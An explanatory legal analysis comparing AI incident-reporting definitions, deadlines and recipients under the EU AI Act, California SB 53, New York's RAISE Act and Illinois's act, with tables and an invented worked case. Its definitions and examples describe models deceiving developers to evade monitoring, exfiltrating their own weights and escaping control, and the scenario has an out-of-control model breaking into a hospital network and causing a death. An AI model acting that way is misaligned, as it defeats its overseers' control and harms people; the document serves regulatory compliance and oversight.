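# Overlapping deadlines for reporting AI incidents in the EU, California and New York, and rules that let one report count for another

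## Who must report AI incidents, and to whom

AI incident reporting means notifying a public authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or has behaved in a way that makes such harm much more likely. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required it of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California followed in January 2026 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

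Incident reporting is meant to give authorities early warning. The California legislature said that timely reports keep public authorities informed of emerging risks and help them respond if a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities, in the findings that open SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. New York's legislature adopted much the same finding. The laws differ in what they count as an incident, how quickly the developer must act and which office it must tell, so a company may have to send several notices on different days for a single event.

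### The notification clock

A notification clock is a legal deadline for telling an authority about an event. It has four parts: a triggering event, a starting moment, a period, and a recipient. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it.

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as how long it is. Incidents tend to come to light in stages: an engineer notices something odd in the logs, a team investigates, and some days later a manager concludes that the event meets the legal definition. If a 72-hour deadline runs from when the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, it may expire before a 72-hour deadline that runs from the manager's conclusion has begun.

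The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and a voluntary EU code supplies specific time limits. The recipient can also depend on the danger. California and New York each have a second deadline, of 24 hours, for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In those cases the developer must alert whichever authority is appropriate to the emergency, which may be the police. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads the New York requirement as an addition to the ordinary report, so that a developer that has called the police must still notify the state's AI office.

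### The European Union

The AI Act requires incident reports from providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. Under *Article 51* (European Commission's consolidated text), a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, however much computation its training used.

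A provider can challenge the presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in that notice that the model does not belong in the category. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider's obligations end only when the Commission tells it so; if not, they apply from the date the model crossed the threshold.

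Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, they also report to national authorities "as appropriate". Providers may rely on the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, to show that they comply. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed it.

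The duty to report began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to enforce it did not begin until 2 August 2026. A provider that failed to report in the year between was still breaking the law. These powers include demanding information, requiring a provider to reduce a risk, ordering a model off the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission describes them as tools for cases where its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers are not enough.

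The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain biometric tools, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone incident reporting for general-purpose models. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers took effect. The amendment rewrote points (a) and (c) of Article 113, which sets the Act's start dates, and added a point (d), but it did not change point (b), which governs general-purpose models. The consolidated version on ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, still gives 2 August 2025 for the duties and, through the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026 for the article on fines.

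The amendment did add a separate but similar duty. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will in most cases report serious incidents involving that system to the AI Office instead of a national regulator. This duty concerns finished applications, and the rules that classify them as high-risk will not apply before December 2027.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so in December 2026 whether a provider owes the AI Office a report can still depend on when the model was released.

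### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which is ten times the EU threshold. A company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations would presumptively have to report incidents in the EU but not in California.

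The California threshold is also more rigid, because no state official can bring a smaller model within the law or exempt a larger one. The state's Department of Technology must, however, recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, which leaves some doubt about whether the law covers companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, such companies become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, but SB 53 has no equivalent fraction.

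Under a second test, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework and regularly sending Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. But every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue. This includes a start-up with almost no income that has raised enough to pay for a very large training run.

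Cal OES is California's emergency-management agency. It must also give the public a way to report incidents, though they have no duty to do so. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but Cal OES and the state Attorney General may pass them to the Governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary with the companies' identities removed.

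### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the earlier text. The new text has California's thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million, and its definition of a critical safety incident is the same in substance. As in California, all frontier developers must report these incidents, not only large ones.

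The administrator is a new office inside the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office receives the reports and can write further rules. To build, release or run a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs, so the office will know in advance which large companies it is dealing with. It must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

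The state Attorney General is the main enforcer and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to report, though they have the same duty to do so.

As of early December 2026, these requirements do not yet bind anyone. A developer that identifies an incident before 1 January 2027 has no duty under the RAISE Act to tell DFS at that point. It is less clear whether a developer must report an incident that happens in late December and is discovered in January. The reporting deadline runs from when the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident occurred, rather than from when it happened, and the act has no transitional clause to settle the question.

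Illinois is the fourth regime. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, reports will go both to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the state Attorney General.

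### The missing federal duty

No US federal statute places a general duty on AI developers to report incidents, and states have openly moved to fill that gap. When Illinois's frontier AI law was signed, Governor JB Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported. The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois had together created what is essentially a national framework. The Trump administration has favored a single federal law over differing state laws.

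Federal law can change a developer's obligations to a state through preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law. This happens when Congress provides for it in a statute or when a state rule conflicts with a federal one.

A deemed-compliance rule treats a company that has met one law as having met another. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both include such a rule for incident reporting, but it applies only after the state adopts a regulation, called a designation, that names a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute.

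Preemption can remove a state deadline against the state's wishes, whereas deemed compliance lets the state keep its reporting requirement and choose which federal rule, if any, can satisfy it.

### Why one company answers to several authorities

Which laws apply to a developer depends on its models and markets, not on where an incident occurred, so the developer cannot choose its regime. The AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, including one with no establishment there. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include access through an online interface, downloads, cloud services and models built into other applications. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model that a company builds, releases or runs in New York, even if only partly there.

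SB 53 is less explicit about where it applies. It defines a frontier developer by the size of the training run and has no geographical element, so any limit has to come from the general rules on how far a state's authority extends. This makes little practical difference to a company that builds its models in California or sells them there.

The leading developers meet all of these conditions in the ordinary course of business. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the California, New York and Illinois statutes become a de facto national standard, because companies with advanced models will deploy them in those states as well as nationwide. The location of the harm does little to limit which regimes apply. California's and New York's definitions of a critical safety incident have no geographical condition, and neither does the reporting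 clause in Article 55. If a model on sale in Paris, Los Angeles and Manhattan causes a death in Tokyo, its developer has to consider all three regimes.

The overlap is incomplete for models that fall between the two compute thresholds, and also for models that a developer keeps for its own use. The state laws clearly cover incidents with internally used models, since the reporting forms must include whether an incident involved internal use. In the Commission's interpretation of the AI Act, internal use counts as placing a model on the market when it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. An incident with a purely experimental model in a California laboratory could therefore be reportable to Cal OES but fall outside the AI Act.

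Where the duties overlap, a company must meet each of them. The RAISE Act describes its obligations as "cumulative" with those under other laws, and its deemed-compliance clause covers only federal rules. A report to Cal OES or the AI Office therefore will not satisfy the duty to report to DFS.

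## Which events must be reported, and how fast

California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a reportable event, which in most cases requires a death or injury. The EU's definition is wider, covering thefts of model data and security breaches that hurt nobody, single deaths during ordinary use of a model, and violations of fundamental rights. However, a model that deceives its own developer can be reportable in the three states before any harm results, while in the EU deception alone is not a serious incident. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days and start at different moments.

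### California's critical safety incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a frontier model gets out of control, and this kills or physically injures someone.
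- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so security specialists consider weight theft one of the worst things that can happen to an AI company. Under SB 53, however, a developer does not have to tell Cal OES about a theft that injures nobody, even if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model. It also does not have to report a model that escapes its test environment and moves through other companies' servers without hurting anyone.

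A committee of the California State Assembly noted in its analysis of the bill that amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". An event can therefore become reportable long after it happens. A theft of model weights in March that leads to an injury in October becomes a critical safety incident in October. For incidents involving model weights or loss of control, however, "bodily injury" to one person is enough, and the act does not require the injury to be serious.

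The bar for a catastrophe is much higher. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
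- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight matters a good deal for cyberattacks. If a criminal uses a frontier model to break into a chain of hospitals and directs it closely at every step, the attack does not clearly meet the condition, even if the damage passes $1 billion, because a human was supervising the model. An attack that the model ran by itself would meet it.

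There are three exclusions: risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not contribute materially. A developer could also argue that a truly novel disaster was not "foreseeable", and so was never a "catastrophic risk" under the statute. If the disaster involved a loss of control and an injury, it would still be reportable.

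Deception is the only category that requires no harm, but it has several limits. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer, so misleading a customer does not count. The exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so a model that hid its actions from its developer's monitoring during an ordinary coding test could still fall within the definition. The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to apply because the act provides no measure for it. The developer judges this first, and two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same behavior.

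SB 53 does not define "loss of control" either. An AI agent that ignores an instruction to stop and deletes a file it should have kept is in some sense out of control, but whether the term covers this case matters only if someone is hurt.

### New York's and Illinois's versions

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), the definitions section of the amended RAISE Act, has the same four categories in California's wording. Its definition of catastrophic risk is the same too, down to the 50 people and the $1 billion. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, a copy of the section checked in November 2026, the text has not changed since April. The differences from California lie around the definition:

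- New York's deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days, and it can start on a reasonable belief.
- California encourages developers to report incidents with models too small to be frontier models. New York has no such clause.
- New York defines a "person", and so a frontier developer, as an individual or a nongovernmental organization or group. SB 53's own list of definitions has no entry for the word.
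- New York's office can add reporting requirements by rule, under the power set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*. These may include information about what happens after an incident.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as the law firm Willkie (2025) summarized it, but the 2026 amendment dropped this test. A theft of model weights could have met the test without causing an injury.

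Illinois also uses the same four categories and, like California, encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models. Its act specifies that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, and so cannot push an event over the $1 billion threshold.

### The EU's serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" involving their models, but Article 3(49) defines that term for AI systems, meaning finished applications, rather than the models inside them. The definition fits better with Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report to national market-surveillance authorities.

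An incident or malfunction of a system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Digital Omnibus did not change this list. In the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, the Omnibus's changes to Article 3 concern the term "safety component" and categories of company size.

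The European Commission (2025) extended the four outcomes in Article 3(49) from AI systems to models by interpretation. Under paragraph 103 of its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the AI Office applies them to any incident or malfunction of a model. The paragraph also goes beyond Article 3(49) by adding serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of the model's parameters. The Commission includes these breaches because they are relevant to two other duties in Article 55, to manage systemic risks and to keep the model secure.

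The Code of Practice adopts the same addition. It defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from their secure storage, whether by an unauthorized person or by the model itself. An intruder who reaches the weights but does not take them could therefore trigger a report. The Code also defines a "near miss" as a case in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. Providers do not have to report a near miss by itself, though data about it may belong in the report on a later incident.

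The EU duty to report thefts and breaches that cause no further harm rests on guidelines and a voluntary code. A provider whose model weights were stolen, and that had not signed the Code, could argue that the statutory definition does not cover the theft. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision, and the Commission says it might revise the guidelines in response to the court's rulings. A signatory would find the argument much harder to make because the Code expressly names such breaches. Even so, the law firm Latham & Watkins said the Code leaves open questions about the criteria for reporting serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's July 2026 incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

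The EU test for causation is looser than the states'. It covers harm that the model led to only "indirectly", whereas the state definitions use "results in", "causing" and "materially contribute".

### The deadlines

The table gives the time limits for a first report. Those for New York and Illinois apply from 1 January 2027.

| Regime | Event | Deadline | Starts when the developer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
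| EU, Code signatories | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU, Code signatories | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement | Same |
| EU, Code signatories | Death of a person | 10 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement | Same |
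| EU, Code signatories | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement | Same |
| EU, other providers | Any serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | Same |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident | Cal OES |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | determines that one has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | DFS |
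| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | learns facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| California, New York and Illinois | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | discovers that the risk exists | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The Illinois act sets a deadline of 72 hours, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same figure, though some secondary accounts give 15 days, the same as California. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the act takes effect in two stages. Incident reporting is in the first, and the rules on safety frameworks and audits are in the second.

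The EU sets its deadlines by the kind of harm, with the shortest for infrastructure. A signatory to the Code has two days to report a lasting failure of a power grid but ten to report a death. California, New York and Illinois set theirs by whether people are still in danger. For all other critical safety incidents, New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which is shorter than the Code's deadline for everything except infrastructure. California's ordinary deadline is the same as the Code's longest.

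The EU deadlines come from Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) and apply "save in exceptional circumstances", a phrase the Code does not explain. A provider that has not signed the Code has only the statutory phrase "without undue delay" as a guide, but is still likely to meet the Code's deadlines in practice. In its guidelines, the Commission calls on non-signatories to explain how their own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. A company that allowed itself 30 days to report a death would have to justify the difference.

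Only the EU has fixed deadlines for follow-up reports. While an incident remains unresolved, a signatory must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident is resolved once the provider has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the signatory may cover them in the report on the first one, provided it meets that report's deadline. In the three states, a developer that learns more "may file an amended report", but need not. New York's office could change that through its rulemaking power.

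### What starts each clock

**California.** The 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident". SB 53 does not define discovery, and its wording supports two readings. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) took the law to require a report only when an incident had definitively taken place, which would let a company investigate for several weeks before the 15 days began. The Attorney General could instead argue that a company discovers an incident when it finds the facts that make it one, even if no one has yet applied the legal label.

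**New York.** The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72-hour reporting period at either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

In her account of the deal in December 2025, Governor Hochul mentioned only one of these. Her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), started the 72 hours from "having made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred. Legislators described the agreement differently. According to the sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers would have to report whenever they reasonably believed an incident had occurred. The final text matches the legislators' description, so a company that wrote its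 procedures from the governor's message could start counting too late.

In New York, the safer course is to count the deadline from whichever comes first, the developer's formal determination that an incident occurred or its having grounds for a reasonable belief that one did. The word "or" in the text, read literally, might let the developer choose between the two. But a company will almost always have grounds for a reasonable belief before it reaches a formal determination, so if it could wait for the determination, the words about reasonable belief would have no effect.

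The Illinois act avoids this problem by using only one starting point, the moment when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". In both states, the test depends on the facts the company has, not on when it formally draws a conclusion from them. Neither act specifies whether an engineer's knowledge of those facts is enough or whether the legal department must know them too.

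**The EU.** Each reporting period in the Code starts when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". If a provider reads about a power failure on Monday but learns only on Thursday that its model was involved, the two days run from Thursday. The Code also requires a report when the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, but it does not separately define when the period starts in that case. The most natural reading is that a well-founded suspicion counts as awareness, because a provider that could wait for certainty would never have to report a suspicion.

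A company that reports early risks putting in writing a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. The Code's recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to reduce that risk. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm act legal, compares this with the EU's data breach rules, under which notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

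**Imminent danger.** In the three state laws, the 24 hours start when the developer "discovers" that an incident "poses an imminent risk" of death or serious injury. The event must already be a critical safety incident, and the developer must discover the danger as well as the incident. If thieves copy a model's weights and announce that they will use them to attack a hospital the next day, the danger is imminent. But the theft is not a critical safety incident because nobody has been injured yet, so the 24-hour duty does not apply. Of the four categories, only deception can start the 24-hour clock before any harm has occurred.

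The recipient must be an authority appropriate to the incident "and as required by law". That last phrase leaves some doubt about whether the clause creates its own duty or applies only when another law requires the disclosure. California and New York make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so one could argue that the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report, although Wiley Rein reads the New York act differently. Illinois left out "subject to", and its two duties simply follow one another.

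All these starting points depend on what the company knows, which gives it some reason not to search thoroughly for incidents. The Code requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to help customers and other outsiders report incidents to them or to the authorities. SB 53 addresses the problem less directly, by requiring large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but have no such duty to set up a process for finding them.

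### The same events under each regime

The next table applies the definitions to seven events involving a frontier model that is on sale in the EU and the three states and whose developer has signed the Code. The three states share a column because their definitions match.

| Event | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody suffers an injury | Yes, within 5 days | No |
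| A model attacks another company's computers by itself, causing $200 million in losses but no injuries | Yes, within 5 days | No |
| One user dies after following a model's advice, with the model under normal control | Yes, within 10 days, if the advice led to the death | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, and one person dies as a result | Yes, within 10 days | Yes |
| A model's error does lasting damage to a power grid, with no injuries and losses below $1 billion | Yes, within 2 days | No |
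| A model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception | No | No |
| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitoring during ordinary work, showing a materially increased catastrophic risk | No, unless a breach or other listed harm follows | Yes |

The cyberattack would become reportable in California and New York if the damage exceeded $1 billion, or if the developer had lost control of the model and someone was hurt. The EU guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which most naturally describes attacks on the developer. The Code's wording fits an attack by the model better, since it covers any serious breach that the model's involvement led to.

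Whether the two-day deadline applies to a power grid outage depends largely on the word "irreversible". The deadline might not apply if engineers restored the supply within a few hours. The provider would then have 15 days to report if the outage had seriously harmed property or someone's health, or five days if it began with a cybersecurity breach.

The definitions differ widely on the death of a single user. The EU's covers the death if the model directly or indirectly led to it. The three states' definitions cover it only if it follows from a loss of control or from unauthorized access to the weights, or forms part of a catastrophe. A chatbot that gave a user fatal medical advice while working as its developer had set it up would not normally meet any of the states' conditions.

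Only one of the seven events is reportable in all three jurisdictions. The cases that must be reported in all three are mainly those in which a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers serious harm, those in which unauthorized access to weights leads to an injury, and disasters on the scale that the states call catastrophic. Deception is reportable in all three only when something else has also happened. For example, if a model deceived its developer's monitoring to copy its own weights to an outside server, the EU would treat the event as exfiltration, while the states would treat it as deception if it showed the necessary increase in risk. A minor injury after a loss of control meets the states' test of "bodily injury" but not the EU's test of serious harm to health.

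A developer therefore cannot use the state definition to decide whether it must report an incident in the EU. The AI Office may learn of a theft of model weights within five days, while officials in California and New York have no right to a report unless someone is later hurt.

### Deadlines that run without an incident

Two other kinds of deadline apply even if nothing has gone wrong. In the EU, the two-week notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold can be due before the model is finished. If on 2 August 2025 a model was already in training or planned for later release, the Commission expected notice within two weeks of that date. Signatories of the Code must then finalize their safety framework within four weeks of sending the notice and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code's *Safety & Security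 Chapter*. In California, New York and Illinois, large frontier developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule and informs Cal OES in writing, while in New York and Illinois the state agency must agree to it.

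## One event worked through three sets of rules

The following incident is invented and set in February 2027, when the EU, California and New York duties will all be in force.

A California company sells a frontier model in the EU and the United States. It is a large frontier developer under the state laws and has signed the Code of Practice. The company loses control of the model while using it to maintain company servers. The model breaks into the network of a hospital group in an EU country and shuts down the systems that hold patient records and scans. The outage delays one patient's emergency treatment, and the patient dies that evening. The model does not hide its actions from the company, so the states' deception category does not apply.

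The company finds out in stages:

| Moment | Time in California | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Wednesday 3 February, 01:00 | Nothing |
| First anomaly | Thursday 4 February, 09:00 | An engineer has seen unexplained traffic leaving a server |
| Model's involvement established | Friday 5 February, 11:00 | Logs show that the model broke into the hospital network; the company has no report of anyone hurt |
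| Formal determination | Tuesday 9 February, 10:00 | The hospital group has reported the death that morning, and the company's incident committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident |

California is three hours behind New York and nine hours behind Brussels. All four moments fall on the same date in all three places.

The first two moments do not start any reporting period, because on Thursday the company knows only that a server is behaving oddly. The EU periods start on Friday, when the company learns that its model is involved. The state periods start on Tuesday, when it first has facts about an injury, because a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone.

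### Due dates if the danger is past

Suppose engineers stop the model on Friday 5 February and the hospital group restores its systems the next day. Adding each period to its starting moment gives these dates:

| Report | Starting moment | Period | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, serious cybersecurity breach | Friday 5 February, 11:00 | 5 days | Wednesday 10 February |
| New York, critical safety incident | Tuesday 9 February, 10:00 | 72 hours | Friday 12 February, 10:00 |
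| EU, death of a person | Friday 5 February, 11:00 | 10 days | Monday 15 February |
| California, critical safety incident | Tuesday 9 February, 10:00 | 15 days | Wednesday 24 February |

The EU's five-day deadline falls two days before New York's 72-hour deadline because the EU period started four days earlier. A company that prepared the report with the shortest period first would start with New York's and could miss the EU deadline. Illinois's 72-hour period would run at the same time as New York's.

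The EU deadline for reporting the death depends on what counts as "the incident". If the death is part of the attack on the hospital, the company became aware of its model's involvement on 5 February. If the death is a separate incident, the company became aware on 9 February, and the 10 days end on Friday 19 February. The difference has little practical effect because the report due on 10 February can include the death.

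### Due dates if the danger continues

Now suppose that the model left software behind in the hospital's network, and that this software is still disabling systems on Tuesday 9 February. The four dates above stay the same, and two more deadlines apply:

| Report | Starting moment | Period | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Friday 5 February, 11:00 | 2 days | Sunday 7 February |
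| California and New York, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tuesday 9 February, 10:00 | 24 hours | Wednesday 10 February, 10:00 |

The 24-hour deadline is the shortest of all, but it falls almost three days after the two-day one.

Even if the hospital network counts as critical infrastructure, it is unclear whether the two-day deadline applies, because nobody can know on Sunday whether the disruption will prove irreversible. The Code's rule on suspected incidents covers doubt about whether the model caused the disruption, but not doubt about whether the disruption is irreversible. A company that waits to find out may miss the deadline, so reporting by Sunday is safer.

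The 24-hour duty starts surprisingly late. Patients were plainly in danger on Friday, but the company did not yet know of a death or injury, so neither state required it to warn anyone. It could still have called the authorities voluntarily. When the duty applies, neither act limits the disclosure to American authorities, and the police or cybersecurity agency in the hospital's country could do more for the patients than law enforcement in California.

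### How the starting moment changes the order

These dates assume that the company had no good reason before Tuesday to believe that anyone was hurt. New York's Attorney General could dispute that. The company knew on Friday that its model had shut down a hospital's records, which arguably gave it enough facts for a reasonable belief that a patient had been harmed. The 72 hours would then have ended on Monday 8 February at 11:00, the day before the company learned of the death. Any news reports over the weekend about ambulances going to other hospitals would strengthen the argument.

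The company therefore needs to ask about injuries as soon as it knows its model was involved. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advises developers to make sure their procedures let them distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time for the 72-hour deadline.

Postponing the committee's meeting to Friday 12 February would not extend the New York deadline, because the 72 hours would still run from Tuesday, when the company learned the facts. It might extend the California deadline. If "discovering" an incident means establishing that one definitely took place, the 15 days would start on 12 February and end on Saturday 27 February.

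### Weekends, holidays and time zones

The dates in the tables are based on calendar days, excluding the day a period starts. The EU and both states have general rules that can extend a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday. It is doubtful whether those rules apply to the two-day EU deadline and the 72-hour New York deadline.

**The EU.** The general rules for counting time limits are in the Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971). A period in days starts the day after the event and runs to the end of its last day. Weekends and public holidays count, but if the last day is one of these, the period continues to the end of the next working day. Any period of two days or more must include at least two working days.

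Under these rules the two-day deadline would first move from Sunday 7 February to Monday 8 February, the next working day. The period would then contain only one working day, so the deadline would move again to Tuesday 9 February. The five-day and ten-day deadlines end on working days and would not move.

The regulation may not apply to the Code's deadlines, however. It covers acts of the Council and the Commission, whereas the Code is a voluntary document drafted by independent experts. The Code has no rule of its own for counting days. Even if the regulation does apply, its Article 5 could be read as removing the weekend extension and the two-working-day minimum from reporting deadlines. The article removes both for actions due "at a specified moment", and it also deals with actions due within a given number of days after an event. Given these doubts, it is safer for a signatory to plan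 to file on Sunday.

Under the regulation, the relevant holidays are those of the place where the action is due. For a report to the AI Office, that suggests Brussels holidays, and probably Brussels time. A midnight deadline in Brussels falls at 15:00 in California. If the five days instead run hour by hour from Friday at 11:00, they end on Wednesday at 11:00. The company can satisfy both readings by filing before then.

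**California.** SB 53 does not explain how to count the 15 days, so the state's general rules apply. Section 12 of the Code of Civil Procedure leaves out the first day and includes the last. Section 12a, which also covers time limits in other state statutes, moves a deadline that falls on a Saturday, Sunday or holiday to the next day that is none of these. The deadline of Wednesday 24 February would not move. If the 15 days ended on Saturday 27 February, the company would have until Monday 1 March.

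**New York.** The RAISE Act has no counting rule either. Section 25-a of the state's General Construction Law extends a period that ends on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday to the next business day. The 72 hours end on Friday 12 February, Lincoln's birthday, which is a public holiday in New York. The following Monday is Washington's birthday, so the next business day is Tuesday 16 February, a week after the company learned of the death.

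A developer would be unwise to rely on this. Section 25-a applies to periods computed from a certain day, but the RAISE Act counts hours from the moment of a determination or a reasonable belief. Extending the deadline from three days to seven would also defeat the purpose of a deadline that the legislature set in hours. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the 24-hour duty in both states.

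### What California and New York require in a report

Both states ask for the same four items. California's are in section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, and New York's are in the amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. For the invented incident, the company could answer as follows:

- **Date of the incident:** 3 February 2027.
- **Why it qualifies:** The company lost control of a frontier model, and a person died as a result.
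- **Short and plain statement:** While maintaining the company's servers, the model broke into the network of a hospital group in the EU and shut down its patient-record systems. The outage delayed a patient's emergency treatment, and the patient died. Engineers stopped the model on 5 February.
- **Internal use:** Yes. The company was using the model for its own work.

The company can send the same text to both states. The last sentence of the statement is true only if the danger has passed. If the model's software were still active in the hospital, the report would need to explain that.

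In California the company would file through a secure portal, which Cal OES describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also use the portal, so a nurse at the hospital or an employee of the company could report the incident to Cal OES before the company does.

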